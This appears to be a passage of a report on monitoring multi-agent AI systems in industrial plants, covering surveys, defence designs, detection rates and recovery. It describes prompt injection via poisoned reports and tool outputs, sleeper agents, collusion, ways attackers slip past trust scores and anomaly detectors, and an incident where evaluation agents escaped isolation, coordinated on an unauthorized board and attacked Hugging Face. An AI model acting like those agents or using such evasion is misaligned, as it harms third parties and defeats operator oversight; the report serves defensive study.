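A full trace from the factory team might show that the first agent read a contractor's report at 9:00, the planner changed the schedule at 9:05 and the third agent issued a work order at 9:10. It might not show whether the report or a 9:03 vibration alarm led to the work order. A provenance graph would, because it links each event to the earlier ones it depended on. Of the 20 works with full traces, only one, Agent-BOM, has an explicit dependency or provenance graph.

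Even a graph doesn't prove what caused the shutdown order. Yang and colleagues recommend testing a suspected path by replaying the run or removing a step. The testers could delete the contractor's sentence, run the team again and see whether it still orders the shutdown.

One out of 20 is low, but not every evaluation needs such a graph. Researchers can measure how often an attack succeeds without one. The graph matters when they make claims about how an attack spread, which agent was responsible or where to put a defence. Recording these links is also easier for researchers than for operators, because researchers usually build the system themselves and can log whatever they like. If researchers rarely record the links, factories probably don't record them often either, but this is a guess, since the audit didn't include any factories.

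In 42 of the 44 works, the set of agents is fixed before the run begins. The other two let agents create new ones during a run, within limits and under a single administrator. So there is very little evidence on how well monitoring works when unfamiliar agents join, which is close to the situation Karnouskos considered daunting. For example, a monitor that has learned how four batteries behave might mistake a fifth for an attacker or fail to watch it.

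Researchers do study detection. Yang and colleagues list detection and intervention among the settings that evaluations cover most often, and 16 of the audited works test both an attack and a defence. They also describe many published methods for finding harmful agents from their messages and connections. Recovery, such as finding and correcting every document and order that a contractor's report influenced, gets less attention than prevention and containment.

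The results are also hard to compare. Thirteen of the works calculate an attack success rate, but they don't all count the same thing. Suppose an attacker sends ten malicious messages in each of ten runs. Ten of the 100 messages succeed, with at least one success in six of the runs. The success rate is 10% per message and 60% per run. An operator choosing between two monitors using published rates could easily compare a per-message rate with a per-run rate.

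Only 18 of the works give the exact number of agents. This is a serious omission for monitoring, because the number of agents affects the chance of missing an attack and the rate of false alarms. Of the 36 works on effects with no single-agent equivalent, such as collusion, only 12 include a comparison that isolates the effect of interaction by varying the relation between the agents.

### What operators say they can see

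Surveys of industrial security staff show more directly what operators have installed. SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, has run one since 2017. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports answers from 330 professionals, many of them security analysts, managers and architects. Of the respondents, 20% worked in energy, the largest sector, and 183 worked for organizations headquartered in the United States. Dragos, which sells security products for operational technology (OT), states in *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025) that it sponsored the research.

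Only 49% of respondents said they were using detection capabilities specific to industrial control systems and operational technology (OT). Of those, 26% called their capabilities highly effective and 53% moderately effective, so about 13% of all respondents had capabilities they rated highly effective.

Another question concerned the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, a model of the steps an attacker takes from first access to an effect on industrial equipment. Of the respondents, 13% reported full visibility, 42% partial visibility with major gaps, and 31% minimal or no alignment between office IT and OT. Christopher calls the 42% "a clear majority", but it is less than half, and the three groups add up to only 86%.

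*Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, an article in a manufacturing trade publication, reports that the largest monitoring gaps are at levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue model, which divides a plant into layers from the physical equipment up to the office network. Systems at these levels supervise and coordinate production, so agents that negotiate set points or plan work would often run there.

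Language-model agents may also run on outside servers, where monitoring is weak too. Only 13% of Christopher's respondents reported fully integrated visibility and monitoring of their cloud connections, while 58% reported gaps or minimal coverage.

Monitoring is much more common than it was in 2019, but it may have stopped spreading. SANS Institute's *2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress While Highlighting That Major Gaps* gives the share of respondents with OT-specific monitoring as 33% in 2019 and 52% in 2024. The 2025 figure of 49% looks like a small decline, but even a random sample of 330 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and people who answer a security survey aren't a random sample. Also, the 2024 figure is for "monitoring" and the 2025 figure is for "detection capabilities". SANS Institute plans to present its ninth annual survey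 on 10 November 2026.

The survey has no question about whether anyone compares what different agents or controllers send one another. The detection tools it lists include software on engineering workstations, passive and active visibility tools, signatures of known attacks, and anomaly detection that interprets industrial protocols. An operator could have all of these and still never check whether battery D's proposals respond to those of its neighbours. An engineer could write a custom rule to check this, but the survey wouldn't distinguish it from any other custom rule. The 49% is therefore probably an upper limit on how many respondents monitor exchanges between industrial agents, and the true figure could be far lower.

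Government assessments avoid the problem of operators rating themselves, although they usually cover few sites. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the US Coast Guard published *CISA and USCG Identify Areas for Cyber Hygiene Improvement*, about a search for intruders at one critical infrastructure organization. They found none, but they couldn't carry out all the searches they had planned, partly because the organization didn't collect enough logs. They could therefore have missed an intruder.

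### Why operators don't install more

Old equipment is the most obvious obstacle. *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* notes that it often doesn't work well with modern AI tools. Sensors and devices from different makers may be incompatible, and many have too little computing power to run security software. A central monitor could still read their network traffic, but it might not have a record of what a device calculated or why.

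Operators also worry about disturbing production. A passive monitor copies traffic, while an active one queries devices, and old controllers may not handle unexpected queries well. Christopher's survey qualifies its answer option for active tools with "where safe and possible without negative impacts to operations". The University West researchers add that the need for uninterrupted operation rules out heavyweight defences in many systems. For example, if a control loop must react within 100 milliseconds, a monitor that holds each message for 50 milliseconds to check it uses half that time.

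Responsibility is often divided too. The IT department typically runs the office network, while engineers run the equipment. Half of Christopher's respondents described their IT and OT teams as coordinated but separate. A SANS Institute post recommends assigning responsibilities across OT, IT and engineering well before an incident. Agents make these responsibilities harder to assign because an exchange between agents can cross departments. If the maintenance department owns the planner and the IT department owns the work-order agent, each may check its own agent and assume the other checks the schedule passed between them.

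Money and staff are limited. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms* quotes Matt Wiseman of the security company OPSWAT as saying that most organizations give OT less than 25% of their security budgets. That may be enough, since a company may have far more office computers than controllers. OPSWAT also benefits if companies spend more. Regulation appears to increase spending. Among Christopher's respondents, 72% said that compliance requirements had led to investment in logging, monitoring and detection. People who understand both AI and cybersecurity are also scarce, according to the University West researchers.

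A better reason to hesitate is that a monitor with access to everything is itself a risk. Yang and colleagues point out that broad oversight concentrates sensitive data and control in one place. Sensor data and operating logs can contain production secrets, so a manufacturer may not want to copy every message between its agents to one server, especially one run by a supplier.

These are reasons for not monitoring OT in general. Nobody in these sources asked operators why they don't monitor exchanges between agents, and many operators probably had no agents yet.

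### How long attacks went unnoticed

In Christopher's survey, 22% of respondents reported at least one security incident in the past year, which is about 73 people if all 330 answered. The table shows how long detection took after the attacker got in.

| Time to detection | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 hours | 49% |
| 2 to 7 days | 14% |
| 8 to 30 days | 8% |
| More than a month | 17% |
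| Unknown | 13% |

The industry seems to be detecting incidents faster. SANS Institute's *The 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* says the average detection time fell from "days" in 2019 to "hours" in 2024. Christopher writes that, on average, organizations now detect and contain incidents within 48 hours. This may be roughly true of a typical incident, but it isn't true of the mean. In his more detailed figures, 2% of incidents took about a year to detect and another 2% took longer. Even if every incident took the shortest time in its category, and those with unknown detection times took none, the mean time to detection would be more than three weeks.

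How quickly an attack is detected also depends on its kind. Ransomware played a part in 38% of the incidents, and attackers who use it have to announce themselves to get paid. Someone who makes a battery deliver slightly too much power has no reason to reveal it. Fast detection of ransomware is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an operator would notice a compromised agent.

Stuxnet shows how long a quiet attack on industrial equipment can last. The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported the worm in June 2010. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), from the security company Symantec, dated the earliest known sample to June 2009, which suggests a lag of about a year. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013) described an older version that had been submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, more than two and a half years before the worm was recognized.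 Both figures are only rough guides to the detection lag at the targeted nuclear facility, because they measure when outsiders identified the worm, not when it reached the plant or when the plant's operators understood what was wrong.

The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 was much easier to notice. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, describes it in *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The farms kept generating electricity but lost communication with the grid operator. At the heat and power plant, the attackers had been inside the network for a long time and had stolen information before they tried to destroy data. Security software on the plant's computers blocked the attempt.

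The detection lag at that plant was close to zero if measured from the attempted destruction, when software monitoring individual computers worked as intended, but much longer if measured from the break-in. A survey respondent could honestly report either number.

Neither industrial case involved agents that negotiated with or delegated work to one another, so they are evidence about the monitoring of industrial networks and hosts. An incident in July 2026 is more directly relevant. OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and had intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack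 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face could see the attack without necessarily knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI, which ran the agents, took longer to connect them with it.

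METR was able to count the messages and study the agents' reasoning afterwards, so records of both had survived. But the fact that investigators could read these records in August doesn't mean a monitor received them in July. The messages might have stayed on the board without anyone collecting them, or OpenAI might have collected them without any check raising an alarm. The delay alone doesn't show which of these happened.

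The belief that the agents were isolated may have contributed, since someone who thinks agents can't communicate has little reason to monitor their communication. A monitor that watched only one agent could still have caught it posting to an unauthorized board, if the monitor had a rule against such posts. But someone would have had to combine the agents' records to discover that hundreds of them were working together.

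It is a single case, and a test environment for cyberattacks differs from a factory. But it shows that a leading AI company can run over a thousand agents and take more than a week to trace a coordinated attack back to them.

### Who benefits from the figures

Security companies have an interest in showing that operators need their products, and several have used the same 2025 SANS survey to do so. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* concludes that operators need platforms designed for OT, which Dragos sells. Dispel's *SANS State of ICS/OT Security 2025* presents the results as a case for secure remote access, which Dispel sells. Insane Cyber's *Why OT Security Keeps Getting Burned* argues for proactive threat hunting, a deliberate search for attackers who have set off no alarm.

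Some of their statistics prove less than they seem to, though their arguments may still be right. Dragos reports that organizations with comprehensive visibility of their assets are 3.7 times more likely to have full visibility of the kill chain. Knowing which devices are on the network is nearly a precondition for watching an attacker move between them, so a strong connection is unsurprising. The connection doesn't show that buying an inventory tool would give an organization full visibility of the kill chain.

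Companies that sell protection, by contrast, have less commercial reason to emphasize a lack of monitoring. The *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026) from TXOne Networks, which sells protection, draws on a survey of 200 senior security executives and describes a shift from strategies that focus on detection to ones that put protection first.

The SANS survey is only partly independent of the industry. Christopher used to be a director at Dragos and now works for an investment firm that specializes in the energy transition. Robert M. Lee, the head of Dragos, comments in the survey report as a SANS fellow. In a post on Dragos's 2026 report, SANS Institute notes that the SANS survey found the same patterns, including gaps in visibility. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated studies would be, because the two organizations share people and money. When the same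 conclusion appears in SANS, Dragos, a trade magazine and three vendors' websites, the evidence behind it may be little more than one survey of 330 people.

The reviews of agents have a similar weakness when they cite other reviews. The University West study, for example, cites a general survey of AI for its statement about missing decision audits. Citing the study as evidence from industry would therefore turn a remark in that survey into a finding about factories.

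Undetected attacks cause a different bias. In Christopher's survey, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their organization had had an incident. Security Magazine reported that the figure was 48% in the 2021 edition, which the security company Nozomi Networks sponsored. Some of these respondents may simply have been the wrong people to ask.

Poor monitoring can make an organization look safer. If two factories each suffer ten attacks in a year, and one detects eight while the other detects two, a survey would record four times as many incidents at the factory with better monitoring. Lee makes the same point about the industry: "when we look more we start to find more". A rise in reported incidents could therefore mean more attacks, better detection or both.

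Reported detection lags have the same problem, because they cover only attacks that somebody eventually noticed. If an attacker entered a respondent's network two years ago and is still there unnoticed, the respondent appears in the survey as having no known incidents. The true lags are probably longer than the reported ones, and the difference is likely to be greatest for quiet attacks by compromised agents, the kind that monitoring between agents is supposed to catch.

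## Ways of monitoring the whole system, and how well they work

Operators can choose from several designs for monitoring the exchanges between agents, although published tests mostly use simulations or laboratory equipment. Detection rate alone is a poor basis for choosing, because a monitor may detect every attack but raise the alarm only after the attack has stopped a cooling pump, or it may work only as long as the attacker can't change its logs.

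### Five questions about a defence

Yang and colleagues assess a defence by asking five questions:

- Which attack path does it interrupt? Filtering contractors' reports achieves little if a contractor can also edit a manual that the planner reads.
- What can it observe? A monitor that reads messages but not the shared schedule misses whatever travels through the schedule.
- What can it change, and when? Holding back a poisoned summary keeps the schedule clean, but deleting the summary an hour later doesn't.
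- What must it trust? Common assumptions are complete logs, verified identities and a majority of honest agents.
- What can it repair if prevention fails?

The answers can change while a system is running, for instance when new members join. The table gives short answers for four designs.

| Design | Path | Observes | Intervenes | Must trust | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' trust scores | False messages from a member | Each neighbour's past messages | After one or more bad messages | Honest neighbours, lasting identities | Nothing already accepted |
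| Anomaly detection on messages | Harmful text that spreads | Messages and who sent them to whom | Usually after a round of messages | Complete logs, attackers who stand out | Little, though newer versions correct some outputs |
| Provenance records | Outside instructions that gain authority | Origin, purpose and limits of each item | Before an action | Records that survive rewriting | Nothing directly, but it locates copies |
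| Physical checks with network logs | False readings and commands | Equipment and commands | Usually after equipment deviates | At least one sensor beyond the attacker's reach | Nothing, but it shows whether equipment is back to normal |

### Neighbours that keep trust scores

W-MSR discards extreme values but doesn't record who sent them. A trust score keeps that record. Suppose every battery controller signs its messages and has to attach the signed values it last received from its neighbours. In the ring's first round, the consensus rule requires D to move from 100 to 80 kW. A can confirm this without C's log, because D had to attach C's signed value. If D sends 100 again, the check fails. Say each controller starts with a score of 1, loses 0.2 for a failed check and regains 0.05 for a passed one, up to a maximum of 1. Its neighbours ignore it once its score is below 0.5. If D sends 100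 every time, its score is 0.4 after three failed checks, and A and C stop using its values without needing a central monitor.

A more patient attacker can avoid exclusion. D follows the rule for four rounds, then adds 20 kW to its correct value in the fifth. Its score falls to 0.8 but returns to 1 before the next addition. The consensus rule spreads each extra 20 kW over four batteries, so four additions raise the final set point from 70 to 90 kW. The operator can make scores recover more slowly, but an honest controller with an unreliable connection might then be excluded too.

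Neighbours can't check a language-model agent this precisely, because no formula gives the correct summary of a maintenance report. Agents have to judge each other's messages, and their judgements can be wrong or malicious. Two colluding agents can praise each other and mark down an honest third. Among the systems that Yang and colleagues review, SentinelNet assigns credit to agents, while DynaTrust is designed for sleeper agents, which behave well until something triggers them. Sleeper agents are hard to catch with any trust score because they may have a perfect record when they attack. An agent that can rejoin under a new name leaves its bad record behind.

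Waiting for enough evidence also takes time, as in Ahmed's microgrid experiments, where neighbours isolated the lying agent only after about 35 control steps.

### Anomaly detection on the graph of messages

A program can represent a team as a graph, with agents as points and communication links as lines between them, and look for agents whose messages don't fit. *G-Safeguard* (2025) trains a neural network on labelled examples of normal and malicious agents, and cuts the outgoing links of any agent it classifies as malicious. The tests covered attacks through prompts, tools and memory in teams arranged as chains, trees, stars and random graphs. The detector also worked on larger teams without retraining.

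Few operators have labelled examples of attacks on their own agents. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained a detector on normal runs alone. It works as follows:

1. A language model converts each agent's response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
2. For each agent, the program combines the agent's own vector, the average of its neighbours' vectors and the average for the whole team. A small neural network turns the result into one new vector.
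3. During training, the program adds random noise to some normal vectors to imitate attackers. The network learns to keep normal agents close together and the altered ones apart.
4. In use, the program compares each agent's new vector with those of the whole team. The less similar it is on average, the higher the agent's anomaly score.
5. The program cuts all links to and from agents with high scores.

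The score for agent $i$ in a team of $N$ is

$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

where $z_i$ is the agent's new vector and the similarity of two identical vectors is 1. Suppose a team has four honest agents and one compromised agent. The honest agents have a similarity of 0.9 with one another and 0.2 with the compromised agent. Each honest agent scores −0.78 and the compromised one −0.36, so the compromised agent stands out.

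If three of the five were compromised and resembled one another just as closely, they would score −0.64 and the two honest agents would score −0.50, so the program would cut off the honest agents. Miao and colleagues say the team-wide average helps expose coordinated groups, but this probably works only while most agents are honest.

The method is also better suited to teams whose agents have similar roles. Agents that debate the same question should produce similar texts, while a planner's schedule and a work order differ even when nothing is wrong. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) notes that the original tests of G-Safeguard used agents with identical roles. The paper adapted both detectors to recommendation systems, whose agents have different roles, and found that BlindGuard moderately reduced contamination on the user side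 in most settings.

Attackers used in tests may also be easier to spot than real ones. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that detectors based on text vectors can fail when hostile messages resemble normal ones. They suggest also using the model's confidence in the words it generates, and acting early because this signal weakens over successive rounds.

According to *CatchBench* (2026), these graph detectors are mostly evaluated on deliberately inserted attackers, not on ordinary mistakes such as an agent working from outdated data. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in *MAADBench*. They had teams of agents solve escape-room puzzles, labelled every wrong step automatically and tested 25 detection methods. The methods relied heavily on labelled examples, and their performance varied with the language model behind the agents. An operator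 who upgrades the model may therefore need to test the detector again.

Errors that later spread to other steps were among the hardest to detect where they began. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of wrong steps occurred in puzzles that the team still solved, so a monitor that checks only results would have missed them.

Most of these detectors act after a message has arrived. *SAIGuard* (Yang et al., 2026) describes a way to predict how a message would change the receiving agent and block the message before delivery. This could keep a poisoned summary out of the factory's schedule, but every message has to wait for the prediction.

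### Provenance for data and permissions

Provenance records address a different weakness, that an instruction's origin can be lost as agents pass it on. In the factory, the system would label each contractor's report "outside source, may describe faults, may not order work". The first agent's summary and the planner's schedule entry would inherit the label. When the third agent requested a work order, a gate in front of the order system would trace the request back to the contractor and hold the order until a person approved it, without having to decide whether the text was malicious.

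The labels must be specific enough to be useful. Suppose 10% of reports come from contractors and each maintenance plan draws on 20 reports. If the whole plan inherits every label, the share of plans with a contractor label is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

People who have to approve nearly every plan will probably stop reading them. Labelling each schedule entry separately would help, but a language model may use a report without showing which entry the report influenced.

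Permissions can carry records too. The plant manager's permission to stop the pump for one hour could name the manager, the pump, the purpose and the expiry time. Each agent could pass on the same permission or a narrower one, and the order system would reject a shutdown order after the hour had passed. Yang and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind, Agentic JWT, which ties authorization to the user's intent and the workflow. An expired permission prevents another shutdown but does not restart a pump that has already been stopped.

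All of this depends on data passing through monitored channels. Yang and colleagues note that Maris, a system that checks messages and tool calls against a policy, assumes that the relevant data flows pass through its checkpoints. If the planner copies a sentence from a chat window that isn't connected to Maris, Maris has no record of where the sentence came from.

### Four defences on a six-agent system

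Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested signed provenance records and anomaly detection on the same team of six agents, which analysed company filings. An orchestrator divided the work among agents that retrieved documents, ran calculations, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output.

The attacker could plant text in users' requests or in material that the agents read, but didn't control any agent. Paul and Nandy defined 14 types of attack and wrote 700 malicious texts, 50 for each type. They tried each type on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three success rates, so the figures describe a bad case rather than an average one. All three models are now old.

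They tested four defences:

- Signing: agents sign their messages and attach a record of earlier contributors, and receivers set aside unsigned messages.
- Filtering: a program checks every message for the right format, excessive length and hidden instructions.
- Restricted tools: each agent can use only the tools that its role requires.
- Anomaly detection: a separate agent compares messages with the expected workflow and looks for unusual recipients, volumes, content or sequences.

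The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, by point of entry. "Coordination" covers attacks that cascade through the orchestrator, for example by making it send tasks to the wrong agent. The last column is the average of the other four, weighted by the number of attack types in each.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Coordination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
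| Instructions to the agents only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 |
| Signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 |
| Filtering | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Restricted tools | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Paul and Nandy report an overall result of 4.2% with all four defences, but their category figures average 3.2%. Either would be a large improvement on 31.2%. Anomaly detection alone still let through 21.7%, mostly because it did little against malicious text in tool outputs.

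Paul and Nandy also say that anomaly detection caught 84% of cascading attempts. This matches the fall in the success rate from 28% to 4.5%, so it is the share of otherwise successful attacks that failed, not the share of all attempts that set off an alarm. The detector could only read messages and didn't delay them, so something else must have stopped the attacks, and they don't explain what.

Some of the rates don't fit the stated sample size. The coordination category has three attack types with 50 texts each, so a 4.5% success rate would mean 6.75 successes out of 150 attempts. Either the tests with defences used a different number of attempts, or the rates aren't simply successes divided by attempts.

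The result for signing is also surprising, because a misled agent still signs its messages. Paul and Nandy say that injected instructions can't forge a signature. That explains why signing stops fake messages, but not why it also stops genuine messages that mislead. The record of earlier contributors might help if the receiver had a rule about what outsiders may request.

Paul and Nandy revised failed texts to get past the weakest defence, the instructions in the agents' prompts, but kept the texts fixed when they tested the four defences. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The low rates are therefore good evidence that layers of defence stop known attacks, but only weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who has studied them.

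### Physical checks combined with network logs

Physical equipment provides evidence that is not available for a team of text-based agents. Suppose the correct set point for a battery is 70 kW. An operator can compare the command recorded on the network, the power reading on the battery's meter, and the energy that a separate sensor shows the battery has lost in half an hour.

| Command | Power meter | Energy lost | Likely explanation |
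|---|---|---|---|
| 70 kW | 70 kW | 35 kWh | Normal operation |
| 70 kW | 90 kW | 45 kWh | Someone changed the command after the log recorded it, or tampered with the battery. |
| 90 kW | 90 kW | 45 kWh | The controller or the group's decision is wrong. |
| 70 kW | 70 kW | 45 kWh | The battery is delivering too much, and the power meter is hiding it. |

No single column separates all four cases. When the command and the meter both show 90 kW, the battery is following its controller's command, so a physical check finds no fault. The operator has to look at the messages that led to the set point, but will find nothing wrong in them if D's opening proposal was false.

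The University West researchers added a simpler detector to their simulated factory, and it checked only sensor readings. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other: one produces fake data, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell fake from real. The discriminator then flagged unusual readings. It caught 50% of the attacks in the CrewAI version and 43% in the LangFlow version, without false alarms.

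The absence of false alarms in the LangFlow test is weak evidence that the detector avoids them. The test's figures suggest it had only three normal cases. If so, a detector that wrongly flagged half of all normal readings would still have a one-in-eight chance of raising no false alarm. *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* itself warns that a detector like this could mistake a genuinely high temperature for an attack.

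The discriminator scored a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case about 95% of the time in the CrewAI version and 88% of the time in the LangFlow version. A lower alarm threshold might therefore have caught more attacks, but it would probably also have caused some false alarms.

A newer language model than GPT-4o mini might do better in the test without the detector, but the other results depend mainly on the GAN. The simulation is a bigger limitation. A detector that has learned what normal readings look like may accept a replayed reading, because it was normal when the attacker recorded it. In a real plant, the operator could compare the reading with the latest command and with other sensors. The study doesn't show how well that would work, and its detection rates are a poor guide to those in a working factory.

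### How many alarms are real

Real attacks are much rarer than attacks in a test, and this can make a good detector almost useless. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is part of an attack. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of normal exchanges. In a million exchanges, it catches 90 of the 100 malicious ones and raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

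or about one in 112. At a factory with 10,000 exchanges a day, staff would receive about 100 false alarms daily. If each takes five minutes to check, that is more than eight hours of work.

The same detector would look excellent in a typical test. Ma and colleagues compared detectors on data in which 19.68% of the agents' actions were anomalous, and at that rate about 96% of this detector's alarms would be real.

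If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, half the alarms will be real only if the detector wrongly flags about one normal exchange in 11,000. Few tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a monitor that records an AI agent's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a program. In 50 runs, agents carried out a planted malicious instruction 18 times, and the monitor caught 14 of these. The four it missed were all backdoor attacks. It raised no alarm in the other 32 runs, but a monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate would also raise none in 32 harmless runs about half the time.

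Small error rates also add up over a workflow. Paul and Nandy's message filter wrongly flags 2.3% of messages, and their example workflow has 15 messages. If the errors are independent, about 29% of ordinary workflows would have at least one legitimate message flagged.

Requiring a second, independent check greatly increases the share of alarms that are real. Suppose a network alarm counts only if a physical check with the same error rates confirms it. In a million exchanges, the two together catch 81 malicious ones and raise about 100 false alarms, so 45% of the alarms are real. However, the operator misses nine more malicious exchanges than with the network alarm alone. The improvement is smaller if both checks make the same mistakes, as when a maintenance shutdown looks unusual both on the network and in the physical readings.

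### Objections and replies

A central monitor is an attractive target because someone who takes it over can read every agent's messages and suppress alarms. Paul and Nandy gave their monitor read-only access, which stops an attacker from using it to command the agents but not from reading the data. An operator can also keep detailed logs on site for a short time, send the monitor only the fields it needs, and have local monitors raise an alarm if the central one goes silent. These measures make the remaining risk easier to justify.

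Automatic responses can stop production. If the factory's monitor disconnects the planner, no new work orders are issued until somebody restores it. With 100 false alarms a day and a ten-minute disconnection for each, the agents would lose a combined total of more than 16 hours of working time a day. An attacker could also trigger false alarms deliberately to shut the plant down.

The response should therefore depend on what is at stake. A monitor could log most of the suspicious messages for later review and hold only actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, such as stopping a cooling pump. A suspect battery could fall back to a safe fixed power level instead of disconnecting. Researchers have also developed responses that are less drastic than removing every affected agent. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) describes INFA-Guard, which distinguishes attackers from the agents they have misled.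 INFA-Guard replaces the attackers but only corrects the output of the misled agents.

Separate owners, such as four households with batteries, may refuse to share their logs, but some checks require very little sharing. In the trust-score scheme, A learns only the power level that C proposed to D, not C's household consumption.

The households could also share the total of their batteries' deviations from expected output without revealing the individual figures. Each pair of households agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel out when the figures are added, so the company can run a pooled check on all four batteries. The company can't tell which battery caused an alarm, and a compromised controller can submit a false figure. The households would need to agree in advance on what to disclose after an alarm.

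### Why stopping an attack doesn't repair the damage

Cutting off a compromised agent leaves its earlier effects in place. Suppose D keeps sending a value of 100 kW in the battery ring, and A and C exclude it after three failed checks. By then, A, B and C have moved from 40, 60 and 80 kW to 76.25, 70 and 81.25 kW. They carry on without D and settle at about 75.8 kW. They would have settled at 60 kW if they had started without D, so each battery delivers almost 16 kW too much. To correct this, the controllers have to restart from their original proposals, which they can do only if they saved them.

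Text can leave effects in more places. Suppose the factory's operator discovers the poisoned report after 20 minutes and disconnects the first agent.

| What remains | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| A shutdown in the schedule | Remove the entry and any other changes that depended on it. |
| A note in the planner's memory that the pump is unreliable | Find the note and delete or correct it. |
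| A work order | Cancel it and tell the technician. |
| A temporary login that the third agent gave to a repair program | Revoke it and check what the program did with it. |
| A stopped pump | Inspect the equipment and restart it safely. |

According to Yang and colleagues, an operator has to find everything that resulted from the attack, revoke permissions that agents passed on, repair the stored data and check that the system is safe again. Revoking the third agent's login may not be enough if the repair program received its own login.

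Jing, Hu and colleagues write in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) that shared memory makes it much harder to return a system to an earlier state. In the factory, restoring the 9:00 version of the schedule would remove the false shutdown, but also every legitimate change since then. Provenance records would let the operator remove only the entries that depended on the poisoned report. *PropGuard* (2026) proposes a related approach for messages, tracing harmful influence to its source and repairing its effects while preserving harmless information.

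Some effects can't be undone even with a perfect record. If the machinery overheated while the pump was off, restoring the schedule won't repair it, and a technician who read a false report may still believe it. For actions like these, a check before the work order is more useful than a complete record afterwards.
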